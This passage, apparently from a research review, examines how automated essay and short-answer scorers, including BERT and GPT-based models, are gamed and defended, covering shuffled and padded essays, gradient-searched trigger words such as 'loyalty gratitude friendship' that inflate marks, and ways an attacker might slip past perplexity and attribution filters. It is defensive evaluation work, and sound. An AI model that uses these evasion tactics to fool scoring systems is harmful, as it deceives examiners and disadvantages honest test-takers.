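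High QWK figures need the same care. A system that caught every gamed essay but gave every honest essay a 6, regardless of quality, would have a QWK of 0.9 on this invented set. When half the essays are worth zero, QWK mostly measures how well the system finds them. The 0.883 for off-topic essays therefore suggests that the system detected them well, and the 0.651 for shuffled essays suggests that a fair number got through or that honest essays lost marks. Liu and colleagues report that more than 82% of the gamed essays scored below 0.2, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, so up to 18% scored 0.2 or higher.

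It is hard to tell how much the defense harms honest writers. The system reached a QWK of 0.773 on ordinary ASAP essays, ahead of 0.761 for the best earlier network in the comparison. But Liu and colleagues removed the coherence and relevance scores for that test, reasoning that the ordinary data contain no gamed essays, so the result doesn't show how well the defended system scores honest work. The paper also doesn't report how often honest essays were falsely flagged or marked down.

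Like Farag and colleagues, they made their training and test examples by the same procedure. The coherence network trained on a freshly shuffled copy of every essay at each step and was then tested on shuffled essays. The relevance network's off-topic essays came from the other ASAP questions in both training and testing, so it may have learned to recognize those seven topics as much as to judge relevance. Some of those questions also call for a story instead of an argument, which makes a mismatch easy to spot. The relevance network needed only 3 passes through the training data, compared with 120 for the coherence network.

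This is again the first level of test, but with two tricks instead of one. Liu and colleagues had the materials to train on one trick and test on the other, but did not do so. The school uniform essay would probably pass both checks, because it stays on topic and its sentences are in order.

### What sentence order leaves out

Researchers like shuffling because it gives them as many labeled examples as they need without manual annotation. The method rests on the assumption that a model that can spot scrambled text has learned something about good writing, and several groups have tested that assumption outside essay scoring.

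Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Coherence Modeling*, trained five coherence models on shuffled Wall Street Journal articles. The two best picked the original over a shuffled copy more than 90% of the time. All five then chose between a human and a machine translation of the same document. People in a small study clearly preferred the human version. The models chose it between 43% and 55% of the time, and the two that had done best on shuffled text came last, at 49% and 43%. Retraining on translation data improved the results, so the models could learn the task but had not learned it from shuffled news.

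The same models also struggled with light shuffling. When the researchers reordered just three neighboring sentences in an article, the best model's accuracy was 67%. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text? (2021)* found that a transformer identified fully shuffled text 97.8% of the time but did worse when whole blocks of sentences changed places, while human readers did equally well on both. A student who pasted in memorized paragraphs would produce such blocks.

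*Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling* (Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin, 2021) came closest to testing coherence models on fluent machine writing. One earlier model scored 94% on shuffled news and 46% at picking the more coherent of two machine-written summaries, as rated by experts. The paper's own model, which used a stronger pretrained network and harder shuffled examples, scored 98.6% and 67%. The researchers also had people compare short passages by four language models, including GPT-3. After ties and disputed pairs were removed, agreement among the human judges was 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The new model's agreement with the judges was 0.473, hardly better than the earlier model's 0.463.

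Gains from better training on shuffled text carried over to the summaries, which supports the approach. But the raters in these studies were judging coherence, so they could also have rated a fluent but empty passage highly.

Shuffling sentences does not reliably make an essay incoherent. *Is Incoherence Surprising? (2021)* reports that a sentence sometimes follows well from the one that shuffling puts before it. Some readers in Kabra and colleagues' survey gave the shuffled essays the higher mark. A label of zero for every shuffled essay is therefore harsher than many readers' judgments.

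### Later models

Much of the later work still relies on shuffling. *Improving the Generalization Ability in Essay Coherence Evaluation through Monotonic Constraints* (2023), for example, makes its incoherent examples by swapping in sentences from elsewhere in the same essay. In *Analyzing Neural Discourse Coherence Models*, Farag, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) moved beyond shuffling with two sets of linguistic changes that damage coherence in other ways, but they also chose these changes beforehand.

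*DECOR* (2024) uses incoherent sentences from real essays by second-language writers. Two experienced English teachers marked the sentences and agreed closely (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect). A model trained on such examples would at least learn the mistakes learners make, but someone gaming a scorer with smooth, empty sentences makes none of those mistakes.

*Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (Liu and Strube, 2025) appears to describe the newest model of this kind. The model links two sentences if they mention the same things or if a relation such as cause or contrast connects them, and it judges the text partly by its pattern of links. Liu and Strube trained it on human-rated texts instead of shuffled copies. It put TOEFL essays into the correct one of three score levels 78.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a version that used only the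 text. On GPT-3 stories with human coherence ratings, its best accuracy was 69.1%, up from 63.1%.

A recent test on machine-written text concerns the coherence of stories. No test of a coherence model on content-poor essays has turned up, so how these models would treat one has to be inferred from their design and from related evidence. The uniform essay repeats its nouns and fills its sentences with "because" and "in turn", so it would probably have plenty of links in Liu and Strube's system, which may therefore not penalize it.

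However, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation (2026)* discusses a comparison in which human stories scored higher than language models' stories on a set of coherence measures. Machine prose may therefore be less coherent as a whole than its smooth sentences suggest. But even if machine-written essays score lower on average, one could still clear a threshold that designers had set using scrambled text.

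A coherence model can also help the attacker. In a doctoral thesis on coherence modeling, Liu points out that developers can use such a model as the reward when training language models to write more coherently. A program could likewise use the model's score to revise an essay until the score is high enough.

Detecting content-poor writing may require a measure separate from coherence. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts what makes text "slop", the popular word for low-quality machine writing. They grouped density (how much a text says for its length) with relevance and put coherence in a different category. When professional editors marked up news articles and short answers to search questions, lapses in relevance and density were among the strongest predictors that an editor would call a text slop.

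Measuring those qualities automatically went badly. GPT-5, with the editors' full guide in its prompt, identified only 12% of the texts that people had called slop. However, the editors agreed poorly on that overall label, so the label itself may explain part of the failure. They agreed better about density, which is closer to what an essay scorer would need.

*Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing (2026)* describes an essay assessment that leaves out fluency because counting it would favor machine-written text. A language model checks whether the claims, reasons and evidence contradict each other, and whether the reasons support the claims. The support check might catch the uniform essay, but the contradiction check probably would not, because an essay that makes almost no claims has few that could conflict.

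### The case for the defenders

None of this contradicts Farag and colleagues' aims. They target grammatical but incoherent sequences of sentences, and they limit their claim to gaming that involves local coherence, meaning the transitions between neighboring sentences. Their system clearly beat the plain scorer on that target, with little loss in ordinary scoring performance. It would be unfair to call it broken for missing kinds of gaming it was not designed to detect.

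They close with the broader claim that the framework strengthens a scorer against input "designed to trick the system", but shuffled essays are weak evidence for that. Nobody games a test by shuffling a good essay, since a writer who has one does best to submit it unchanged. Shuffling is a proxy for text assembled from pieces that don't belong together. Liu and colleagues go further and sort gamed essays into only two categories, shuffled and off-topic, which leaves out essays that are orderly and relevant but lack substance.

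A coherence model still makes some cheating harder, because a student has to connect memorized sentences rather than string them together in any order. If connected writing is part of what the test is meant to measure, a student who has to do this has earned some of the marks. That argument is weaker when a memorized template or a language model supplies the connections.

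## Scorers trained on examples of gaming

A coherence model checks for one fault that its designers chose in advance. Adversarial training is more flexible because the developer only has to supply gamed examples with the marks they deserve, and training adjusts the scorer to fit them. A program usually generates the examples by copying, padding or scrambling existing text. The developer holds some back from training and then uses them to measure how many gamed answers the retrained scorer still accepts. The developer also tests the scorer on honest answers to see whether ordinary marking has become less accurate.

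If x is an honest essay with human mark y, and x′ is a gamed essay with label y′, retraining a neural scorer m means reducing

Σ (m(x) − y)² + λ Σ (m(x′) − y′)²

λ controls how much the gamed essays count in training. Many developers leave it at 1 and change the number of gamed essays instead. Giving gamed essays too much weight makes the scorer mark down honest essays too, as Farag and colleagues found when they gave shuffled essays a score of zero.

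An invented example shows what the scorer may learn. Suppose it uses only length, and its training essays have 200, 400 and 600 words and marks of 2, 3 and 4. Each extra 100 words adds half a point, so 200 words of padding add a full point. The developer then adds a padded copy of each essay, 200 words longer but with the same mark. The best straight line through all six essays gives 0.36 of a point per 100 words, so the same padding now adds 0.73. But the score of the unpadded 600-word essay also drops, from 4 to about 3.4, because the scorer cannot tell padding from substance by length alone.

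If the padding was a repeated paragraph and the scorer can also detect repetition, it can fit all six essays exactly by keeping the half point for length and subtracting one point for repetition. Honest essays keep their marks, and repeating a paragraph gains nothing. But a student who adds 200 words of new, empty sentences still gains the full point. Neural scorers can also fit their training examples in more than one way, and it is hard to see which features they use.

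### Short answers in a medical exam

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues, most of whom work at the National Board of Medical Examiners, tested adversarial training on a grader called ACTA. They used 36,735 answers to 71 questions from a clinical science exam. Each question describes a patient and asks, for example, for the most likely diagnosis.

To imitate copying from the question, a program picked random words from the patient's description, either in a row, scattered, or limited to medical terms. ChatGPT wrote the case summaries. The lists of several answers included a correct diagnosis, but the exam's rules count such lists as incorrect. These methods produced too many answers to use, so the team kept a random 5%: 14,657 copied answers, 573 summaries and 584 lists. When the grader trained on all three tricks, 70% of each went into the training data and the rest into the test.

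Training the grader on two of the tricks protected it well against the third when the third was lists or summaries, but not when it was copied words. The researchers see the gains as evidence that learning transfers between tricks and might protect against unforeseen ones. They also suggest that training on the most successful tricks helps most. The result for copied words counts against this suggestion, because the grader was trained on lists and summaries, the two more successful tricks, and did not improve.

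The failure may reflect a shortage of training examples as much as a lack of transfer. When copied words were the trick left out, at most 1,157 gamed answers remained for training, compared with more than 15,000 in the other two cases. Small groups also make the smaller differences uncertain. The test that followed training on all three tricks contained only about 175 lists, so the 4.1% that the grader accepted amounts to seven answers.

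It is also unclear how well the defense would work on a new question. The team describes splitting the answers, but not the questions, between training and testing, so the grader's training data probably included gamed answers about the same patients. A new string of words copied from a patient's description is likely to resemble an older one copied from the same description. Because ACTA gives each answer the mark of its closest match, the new string can match the older one and receive its zero.

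The researchers also fine-tuned four other medical language models and combined them with ACTA. Combining the models by majority vote or weighting them with a regression generally helped. When the researchers left copied words out of training, the regression accepted 4.0% of them, the best result for that trick.

GPT-4, given the question and the answer but no adversarial training, accepted 1 of 100 lists and 3 of 100 summaries, but 11 of 100 copied answers. In some of these errors, it seems to have worked out the diagnosis from the question and credited the student with it. It correctly graded 93 of 100 sampled honest answers.

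All of this concerns simulated gaming in one subject, as the researchers acknowledge, and nobody tried to beat the retrained grader.

### Essays with rewritten phrases

Philip and Tashu (2024), in *Phrase-Level Adversarial Training for Mitigating Bias in Neural Network-based Automatic Essay Scoring*, applied the procedure to essays. Their program selects an essay's most important sentences, finds the most distinctive word in each, and blanks out the phrase around it. A language model fills the blank, and a filter keeps the new phrase only if it looks more typical of essays with the original mark than of essays with any other mark. The rewritten essay is given the same mark as the original.

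They tried this on four ASAP questions with three neural scorers: two recurrent networks and a compact version of BERT. In one setting, the program rewrote about 30% of each selected sentence, and the rewritten essays numbered half as many as the originals. These are the QWK figures, averaged over the four questions:

| Scorer | Ordinary training, ordinary essays | Ordinary training, rewritten essays added to the test | Rewritten essays added to training and test |
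|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.745 | 0.628 | 0.795 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 0.740 | 0.618 | 0.792 |
| Compact BERT | 0.731 | 0.630 | 0.788 |

The same method produced the training and test attacks, so this is the first level of test. The retrained scorers did better on the mixture than the original scorers had done on ordinary essays, which is a little surprising. One possible reason is that the program made extra copies of essays with rare marks, and QWK tends to be higher when marks are more spread out. Another is that versions of the same essay may have ended up in both training and test, since the paper doesn't make clear whether the essays were rewritten before or after the split. The last column doesn't separate honest essays from the rest, so we can't tell from it whether retraining helped or hurt their writers.

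More importantly for gaming, a rewritten essay is supposed to deserve the same mark as the original. The drop in QWK shows that rewording made the scorers less accurate, but they may have marked essays down as often as up. Training on reworded essays could help honest writers who use unusual phrases, but we learn little from it about whether a student can get an undeserved high mark.

### Two papers cited against adversarial training

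Singla and colleagues describe adversarial training as ineffective, citing two earlier papers, and propose separate detectors instead. One of those papers tested adversarial training and found that it helped, and the other did not test it.

*Don't take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer* (Ding, Riordan and colleagues, 2020) is a study of short-answer scoring. The title quotes a string of random letters that a scorer accepted as a fully correct answer to a chemistry question, apparently because it contained letter pairs such as "kg". The team generated 1,000 wrong answers with each of 25 methods. These included random letters, word sequences sampled from real answers or general text, lists of nouns, correct answers with the words shuffled, and passages by GPT-2, an early language model.

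On average, a traditional scorer built on letter and word sequences rejected about 77% of these answers, and a neural scorer about 53%. The researchers then added 1,000 gamed answers to the traditional scorer's training data, using one gaming method at a time, and tested the scorer on the other methods. Training on shuffled answers worked best. It raised the average rejection rate across the kinds of gaming and reduced performance on honest answers less than any other countermeasure tested.

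Ding and colleagues conclude that adversarial training was the most promising countermeasure, although the system remained vulnerable. Calling the training ineffective would therefore be too strong. Their result covers only the kind of scorer that was less vulnerable to begin with, and they left defenses for the neural scorer largely to future work.

They also warn that it is easy to reject gamed answers if you ignore the effect on honest writers. Removing the letter-sequence and single-word features from the scorer made it reject nearly all gamed answers of most kinds, but those features also help it give credit for misspelled correct answers, such as "bambboo" in answer to a question about pandas.

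The second paper, *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020), studied language models on general tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and not on essay scoring. On five of these tasks, shuffling the words of one sentence left 75% to 90% of the models' correct answers unchanged.

To make the models more sensitive to word order, the researchers trained them to tell real sentences from copies with two words swapped, then trained them on the ordinary task. Sensitivity rose by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2. For example, on a task about whether a passage answers a question, the model kept 91% of its correct answers after shuffling without the extra training and 82% with it. Accuracy on unshuffled text rose slightly on four of the five tasks.

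The extra training worked, but far from completely. It also differed from what essay researchers call adversarial training, because the models never saw a scrambled input paired with its correct answer on the ordinary task. Pham and colleagues give good evidence that models can ignore word order, but very little about whether adversarial training can protect a scorer.

### Does protection carry over to other tricks?

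Training on examples of gaming seems to help against a new trick when it shares something with the old ones. The improvement Ding and colleagues got from training on shuffled answers looks broad, but 24 of their 25 recipes produce strings that aren't normal sentences, and a scorer that learns to reject one kind of word salad will plausibly reject others. The exception is GPT-2, which produces grammatical passages with wrong content. It is the recipe closest to content-poor text, but it has very little weight in an average over all 25.

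The best evidence of transfer is probably the medical grader's result on lists of diagnoses, because lists differ more from the other two tricks than those do from each other. But the grader may have learned only to reject long answers. An honest answer can be as short as "Guillain-Barré syndrome", while a summary, a string of copied words or a list is usually longer, so rejecting long answers would work against all three tricks. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues don't test this explanation. If it is right, much of the protection might not carry over to essays, where honest answers are long.

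*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tests transfer more systematically, though not on essays. It covers attacks that edit characters or words, attacks that insert whole sentences, and training methods aimed at different attacks. Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against another. In particular, models that resisted word changes did not reliably resist inserted text, which is closer to how students pad essays.

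Combining several kinds of training did better. It could beat training aimed at the specific attack in the test, and it also improved the models' performance on ordinary tasks. The experiments included models that rate a language model's answers while that language model learns to score higher, which makes the language model a kind of adaptive attacker. Adversarial training reduced its ability to exploit the ratings. This is encouraging for essay scoring, but these raters compare answers to a prompt, and their training data and tasks are quite different from those of essay scorers.

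Whether a scorer catches a given trick can also depend on the honest answers in its training data. Laarmann-Quante, Chandler and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilingual Dataset of Adversarial Attacks to Automatic Content Scoring Systems*, trained the same kind of scorer on two sets of English answers to one chemistry question. One set came from high school students and the other from paid online workers, with about 300 answers in each. The scorer trained on the students' answers accepted every nonsense answer assembled from general English word sequences, while the one trained on the workers' answers rejected them all.

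Human raters gave a zero to 43 of the 300 student answers and to 176 of the 328 workers' answers. A scorer trained on few zeros may rarely give one, so some of the benefit of adversarial training could come from adding zeros of any kind, and not from teaching the scorer about a particular trick. Adding the same number of honest answers that deserve zero and comparing the results would test this. The same control would also help with essays, where few honest answers get the lowest mark.

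### Labeling text that says little

Gamed short answers are almost as easy to label as shuffled essays, which a program can mark zero without anyone reading them. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues inserted random adjectives or adverbs into answers that human raters had given a zero. Such insertions are very unlikely to make a wrong answer right, so the altered answers could keep the zero.

Content-poor essays cannot be labeled this way, because how a program generated an essay does not determine the score it deserves. One rater might give the school uniform essay a 2 and another a 3. If a developer labels every such essay zero, the scorer learns to give some fluent, on-topic essays a zero without a reliable way to tell which ones. This would probably lower the scores of honest students who write smoothly but develop their ideas only moderately.

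Asking a language model for an essay worth a 2 does not guarantee one either. *Calibrating Generative AI to Produce Realistic Essays for Data Augmentation* (Wolfe and Barber, 2026) tested how well such essays match their intended marks. The study took 96 essays by ninth graders, 24 at each point on a four-point scale, and used three prompting methods to imitate each one. Expert raters then marked the originals and the imitations without knowing which was which.

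For the real essays, the QWK between the original mark and the expert's was 0.75. For the imitations, it ranged from 0.58 to 0.74, depending on the method. In the worst method, which asked the model to improve on earlier failed imitations, the expert gave the top mark to only 29% of the essays meant to earn it, compared with 92% of the real essays that had originally received it. The expert agreed with the imitations' labels more often at the lowest mark. Even for real essays, the expert gave exactly the same mark as the first rater only 71% of the time, so a single human mark is also a noisy label.

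Those imitations were meant to resemble ordinary student work, including its mistakes. *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) has a similar aim. It describes a language model fine-tuned to write essays with the kinds of errors language learners make, which are then used to train scorers. With enough training essays, these scorers generally beat those trained on conventional machine-written essays, and on one collection they matched or slightly beat scorers trained on real ones. Results were mixed with only 50 or 100 essays.

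This may improve accuracy, but it could make gaming easier. If the weak essays in the training data are weak because of their errors, training on them may strengthen the scorer's association between clean prose and high marks. Defending against content-poor text would require training on polished essays with low marks, alongside polished essays that deserve high ones.

One way to reduce the cost of labeling is to have a language model check whether each label fits its text and discard those that don't. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Aperstein, 2026) uses this method on machine-written student opinions. Agreement between the automatic check and human labels was 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and training on the texts that passed gave better results. But an opinion is easier to check than the quality of an argument. If the checking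 model also overrates fluent prose, it will discard the low labels on fluent but weak essays, which the scorer needs.

Human labels have a limit as well, because adversarial training can't correct raters who overrate fluent, empty essays.

A developer may be able to avoid exact marks altogether. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, the training against inserted sentences doesn't assign a score to the altered text x′. It only adds a penalty when x′ scores higher than the original x:

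penalty = [max(0, m(x′) − m(x))]²

An essay scorer could use the same rule for padding, since adding irrelevant sentences to an essay should not raise its mark. For content-poor text, a developer could take an essay that raters have already marked, replace its reasons and examples with fluent filler, and require the new version to score lower than the original. People would still need to check a sample to confirm that the filler made the essays worse, but choosing the better of two essays is usually easier than agreeing on a mark. The scorer might learn to recognize that particular filler, so the test would need content-poor essays from a different source.

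## Filters tested on known tricks and then on people

Adversarial training depends on examples of gaming, so the scorer may learn to reject only those. A filter trained only on honest essays can avoid this problem by flagging whatever looks unusual. Singla and colleagues built one such filter and another trained on gamed essays. They tested both on a fixed list of tricks, then paid people to try to fool a language testing company's scorers.

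### Marks that rest on a few words

Singla and colleagues began with the weakness the filters were meant to cover. They took 100 essays from each of the eight ASAP questions and ran them through SkipFlow, the memory network and the BERT scorer. To see which words earned the marks, they used integrated gradients, a method that divides an essay's mark among its words. The method starts from an empty essay, which should earn zero, turns it gradually into the real one, and adds up how strongly the mark responds to each word along the way:

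share of word i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the scorer, x is the essay in numerical form, b is the empty essay, and α runs from 0 to 1. The shares add up to the mark, so a word with a share of 0.5 added half a point and a word with a negative share lowered the mark.

The researchers then deleted words, starting with those that mattered least. The BERT scorer kept 95% of its original QWK with a quarter of the words deleted, and the other two scorers tolerated even more deletion. On one narrative question, SkipFlow gave 60% of the essays a higher mark when given only the most valuable 60% of their words. The deleted words included those with negative shares, which helps explain the increase, but the remaining text was ungrammatical and a careful rater would have marked it down.

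Shuffling the sentences changed SkipFlow's marks by 10% on average, compared with 2% for the memory network and 3% for BERT. About half of the marks that changed went up, so the larger change may not mean that SkipFlow's coherence features penalized the disorder. In one example SkipFlow gave an essay 28 out of 30 both before and after shuffling. In another, it gave credit only to words in the first 30% of the essay, so shuffling may have affected its marks mainly by moving different sentences to the front.

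Replacing the most and least important tenth of the words with similar ones changed marks by 2.4% to 9.8%, depending on the scorer. The researchers also reused essays from Kabra and colleagues with false statements added. When one essay opened with the claim that the world is flat, two of the three scorers gave it an extra point out of 30. BABEL's obscure words did not help. "Legerdemain" and "propinquity", for example, had negative shares, contrary to the common view that rare words raise machine scores.

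### Marks that jump

The same scorers overreact to some very small additions. Singla and colleagues searched for triggers, short strings of words that change the mark of almost any essay they are added to. Their program starts with the word "the" repeated, uses the scorer's gradient to find replacements that should move the mark in the desired direction, and keeps the best few combinations as it works through the string. Adding "loyalty gratitude friendship" to essays on one question raised SkipFlow's marks by half the scale on average.

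Finding the trigger words requires access to the scorer's internals, but a student could use them just by memorizing three words. Triggers found on one essay question often worked on another. Many were rare or foreign words, and the training essays containing them had received only a few of the possible scores.

The researchers write that triggers of three or five words succeeded more than 95% of the time, but in their own table, which covers five questions, three-word triggers raised the marks of 68% of essays on average. The rate ranged from 41% to 100%, depending on the scorer and the question. Triggers of 20 words averaged 88%. Short triggers did worst on the question with the longest essays.

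To check what marks the altered essays deserved, the researchers gave two experienced language-testing raters 50 samples from each test, alongside the originals. The raters agreed perfectly that essays with deleted, shuffled or otherwise damaged text should lose marks, except for essays with replaced words, where they recommended a lower mark in 78% of cases. They thought an essay with a trigger should lose a little, so a large rise in its score is clearly undeserved.

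### A filter that looks at each word's share

Trigger words had about three times the share of ordinary words. The first filter, a small recurrent network, uses that pattern to estimate whether an essay contains a trigger. It reads only the sequence of shares, not the words themselves. For each question, Singla and colleagues tested it on 600 examples, half of them with triggers, none of which had appeared in training. Accuracy averaged 94.3% over the 24 combinations of scorer and question.

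They give details for three questions with the BERT scorer. In the table, precision is the share of flagged essays that contained a trigger. The last column is calculated from the other figures and the even split of the test set, and does not appear in their paper.

| Question | Accuracy | Triggers caught | Precision | Honest essays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (argument) | 90% | 99% | 84% | about 19% |
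| 6 (reading response) | 94% | 96% | 90% | 8–11% |
| 8 (narrative) | 99% | 100% | 96% | 2–4% |

The 84% precision depends on a test set in which half the essays are gamed. If one writer in a thousand used a trigger, the filter would wrongly flag about 190 essays on question 2 for every trigger it caught. Even on question 8, it would wrongly flag at least 20 for every one it caught. Singla and colleagues don't report results at stricter thresholds.

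The filter caught triggers that were kept out of its training, which shows that it learned more than a list of words. But all the triggers came from the same search program, which optimized only for changing the mark. An adaptive attacker would add a second goal, such as keeping any single word's share within the normal range. A longer trigger could do this by spreading the gain over 20 words. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it might fail if the spread-out words add less to the mark. Padding is a simpler way around the filter, since a paragraph of ordinary, empty sentences should not produce a spike.

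### A filter that measures surprise

The second filter checks whether an essay reads like normal student writing. Singla and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on honest essays and then used it to calculate each essay's perplexity. If p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gives to word i after reading the words before it, and the essay has N words, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln p(wᵢ) )

If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50.

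An isolation forest then decides which perplexities are unusual. It is a set of random trees, each built from a sample of honest essays. A tree cuts the range of perplexities at a random point, cuts each part again, and continues until the essays are separated. An essay far from the others is usually alone after a few cuts, while one in a crowd takes many. If E is an essay's average number of cuts over all the trees, its anomaly score is

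s = 2^(−E / c)

where c is the average number of cuts to expect for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 essays. An essay that needs 10 cuts scores about 0.51, and one that needs two cuts scores 0.87. Singla and colleagues set the forest to treat the most unusual 1% of its training essays as anomalies. This fixes the rate of false flags at roughly 1%, and on three questions more than 99% of new honest essays did pass.

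The forest never saw a gamed essay in training, yet it caught every BABEL essay and 98% to 100% of the shuffled ones on those three questions. The BABEL result compares well with building the defense into the scorer. Kabra and colleagues tested a BERT scorer that followed Liu and colleagues' two-stage design, which checks for coherence and relevance, and it gave BABEL essays nearly full marks.

The shuffling result is harder to interpret. Singla and colleagues had shuffled both sentences and words in their earlier experiments, but they report one figure for "shuffled" essays. High detection is easy to believe for shuffled words, because a language model assigns them low probability. Shuffling sentences leaves each one intact, so mainly the first few words of each should become less probable.

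Essays with replaced words got past the filter most often, though it still caught 80% to 83% of them. Some of the misses may be harmless, since the raters saw no reason to lower the mark for 22% of these essays, but Singla and colleagues don't report whether the filter and the raters passed the same ones. If they didn't, a student who could try several sets of replacements could get an essay past the filter that raters would have marked down.

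Perplexity is also a poor way to detect triggers. Adding three words that the model gives a probability of 1 in 50,000 each raises the perplexity of a 350-word essay only from 50 to 53. So the two filters catch different tricks, and a system would need both.

### What happened when people tried

For the pilot, Singla and colleagues recruited 3 experts with more than 15 years in language testing and 20 college graduates from the population that takes the company's tests. They paid both groups the local market rate to try to fool the scorers the company was using.

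The participants could consult the researchers' attack tests, so they knew which tricks had worked on similar scorers. The filters were designed to catch the same tricks. Singla and colleagues don't say whether the participants knew there were filters, or whether they saw a mark or a flag after submitting an essay. Without that information, the pilot is best classed as a test with informed attackers, not an adaptive one.

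The participants used nonsense like BABEL's, repeated sentences and words, trigger words, invented words, passages in another language, bad grammar, and parts of the question copied into the answer. Many of these tricks came from the material they had been given. The filters were measured by recall, the share of gamed essays caught, and by F1, which combines recall with precision. On most of the tricks, they reached an average F1 of 0.89 and a recall of 0.92. On bad grammar and partly copied questions, F1 was 0.48 and recall was 0.52.

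Those averages imply a precision of roughly 0.86 for the first group and 0.45 for the second, so more than half of the flags in the second group may have been wrong. But the second group is a doubtful measure of gaming, because bad grammar usually lowers marks and honest beginners also write that way. Honest candidates also often restate the question at the start or end, and the researchers accept that the marking criteria don't allow a scorer to reject an answer for that. They leave both problems for better scorers to solve.

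The result for the first group is encouraging, since people evaded the filters only slightly more often than the prepared tests had, but missing details make it hard to say how encouraging. The researchers don't report how many essays the participants wrote. If each wrote two, a recall of 0.92 would mean about four misses. They also don't report how many honest essays the filters flagged during the pilot, whether the experts did better than the graduates, or what marks the undetected essays received. If four undetected essays each gained two points, later candidates could use them as templates.

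### Essays that are too predictable

Singla and colleagues did not test the perplexity filter on essays written by a large language model, so what follows is inferred from how the filter works.

Such essays tend to have low perplexity because a language model chooses likely words. Repetition also lowers perplexity. If a student types the same 100-word paragraph three times, GPT-2 can predict the second and third copies almost perfectly. If the first copy has a perplexity of 50 and the others 2, the whole essay has a perplexity of about 6, far below that of normal student writing.

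An isolation forest can in principle flag extremes on either side, but its trees place cuts only between the lowest and highest perplexities in the honest essays it was trained on. A new essay with a perplexity below that range falls on the same side of every cut as the lowest-perplexity training essay, so it gets the same anomaly score, whether its perplexity is slightly below the range or close to 1. The filter therefore flags it only if it would also flag the most predictable honest essay.

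Whether the forest would flag very smooth text depends on how the honest essays are distributed. Suppose most lie between 20 and 80, and a few by struggling writers run up to 300. The first cut has a 79% chance of landing above 80, so the high essays are isolated almost at once and get anomaly scores near 0.87. The lowest essay, at 20, has neighbors at 21 and 22 and needs many more cuts. Even if the essays were evenly spread, isolating it would take about six cuts, for a score of 0.67. If only 1% of the training essays can count as anomalies, the high essays would probably fill that quota and very smooth text would pass. In a collection with few high essays, the forest might well flag very smooth text too.

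A language model's essay may not score below the range of honest essays. GPT-2 had been trained on school essays, with their plain words and spelling mistakes, so polished prose might be less predictable to it than to a general model. The filter passes essays inside the range and reliably flags only those well above it, where fluent, empty text is unlikely to fall.

One result from the pilot suggests otherwise. The filters caught repetition with high accuracy, and repetition lowers perplexity. The forest may have flagged low perplexity after all, or the other filter may have detected unusual shares of the repeated words. The researchers don't separate the two filters' results, so we can't tell.

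A designer could add a lower limit on perplexity, but it would wrongly flag some honest writers. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), a study of detectors for machine-written text, found that judging a text by its raw likelihood wrongly singles out formal human writing. Correcting for this removed most of the bias but made the detector worse at recognizing text from different generators. On an essay test, the formal writers are often the strongest candidates. An attacker could also ask the language model for plainer wording and a few mistakes, which might bring the perplexity back into the normal range.

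### Later filters

Das, Vadi and Yadav (2024), in *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection*, also trained a filter only on essays that answer the question. Instead of perplexity, it uses the strings of numbers that a BERT scorer computes at each of its layers. For every layer l it stores the average μ and the covariance Σ of these numbers over the training essays, and measures how far a new essay's numbers h lie from them:

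D = Σₗ (hₗ − μₗ)ᵀ Σₗ⁻¹ (hₗ − μₗ)

The first sum runs over the layers, and Σₗ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in directions where honest essays vary little. An essay whose distance is too large gets a zero. Unlike the isolation forest's score, this distance keeps growing as an essay moves further from the honest ones in any direction.

The distance filter, which learned only from on-topic essays, was better at catching new off-topic essays than a scorer trained on off-topic examples. That scorer learned from off-topic essays written for three other ASAP questions, all labeled zero. It caught between 11% and 93% of off-topic essays from the remaining questions, depending on the question being marked. The distance filter caught 83% to 97%, but between 3% and 26% of the essays it flagged had answered the question.

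Das and colleagues then tested the filter on five known tricks. It caught more than 90% of BABEL essays and about 90% of essays whose middle came from an answer to another question, but only about 75% of essays with famous speeches inserted. About a quarter of the essays it flagged in the speech test were honest. Essays with a great many speech sentences were particularly hard to detect, even though the most heavily padded essays should be the easiest to catch. The researchers report these results at a threshold that balances precision and recall, and finding that threshold requires gamed essays as well as honest ones.

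One of the tricks was machine-written text, and the filter caught 90% to 97% of essays by two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Among these filters, this comes closest to a test on content-poor essays, but the researchers chose those models to produce fluent essays that miss the question. Current models have little trouble staying on topic, and a smooth, generic answer may lie close to the average of the training essays. Das and colleagues acknowledge that there may be unknown ways to deceive the system, and nobody tried to find one.

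There is even less evidence on graders built on large language models. According to *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), how these models react to atypical answers is not well studied. The paper recommends including such answers in fine-tuning, then documenting how accurately the grader marks them.

The hardest test of any filter here took place on a live exam. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) describes Pearson's filter for catching memorized fill-in-the-blank templates on its English exam. The filter compares each answer with the question and a list of known templates, allowing for small changes in wording, and counts the words that match neither. A classifier uses those counts to decide whether the answer relies heavily on a template. Pearson can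 add new templates to the list without retraining the classifier.

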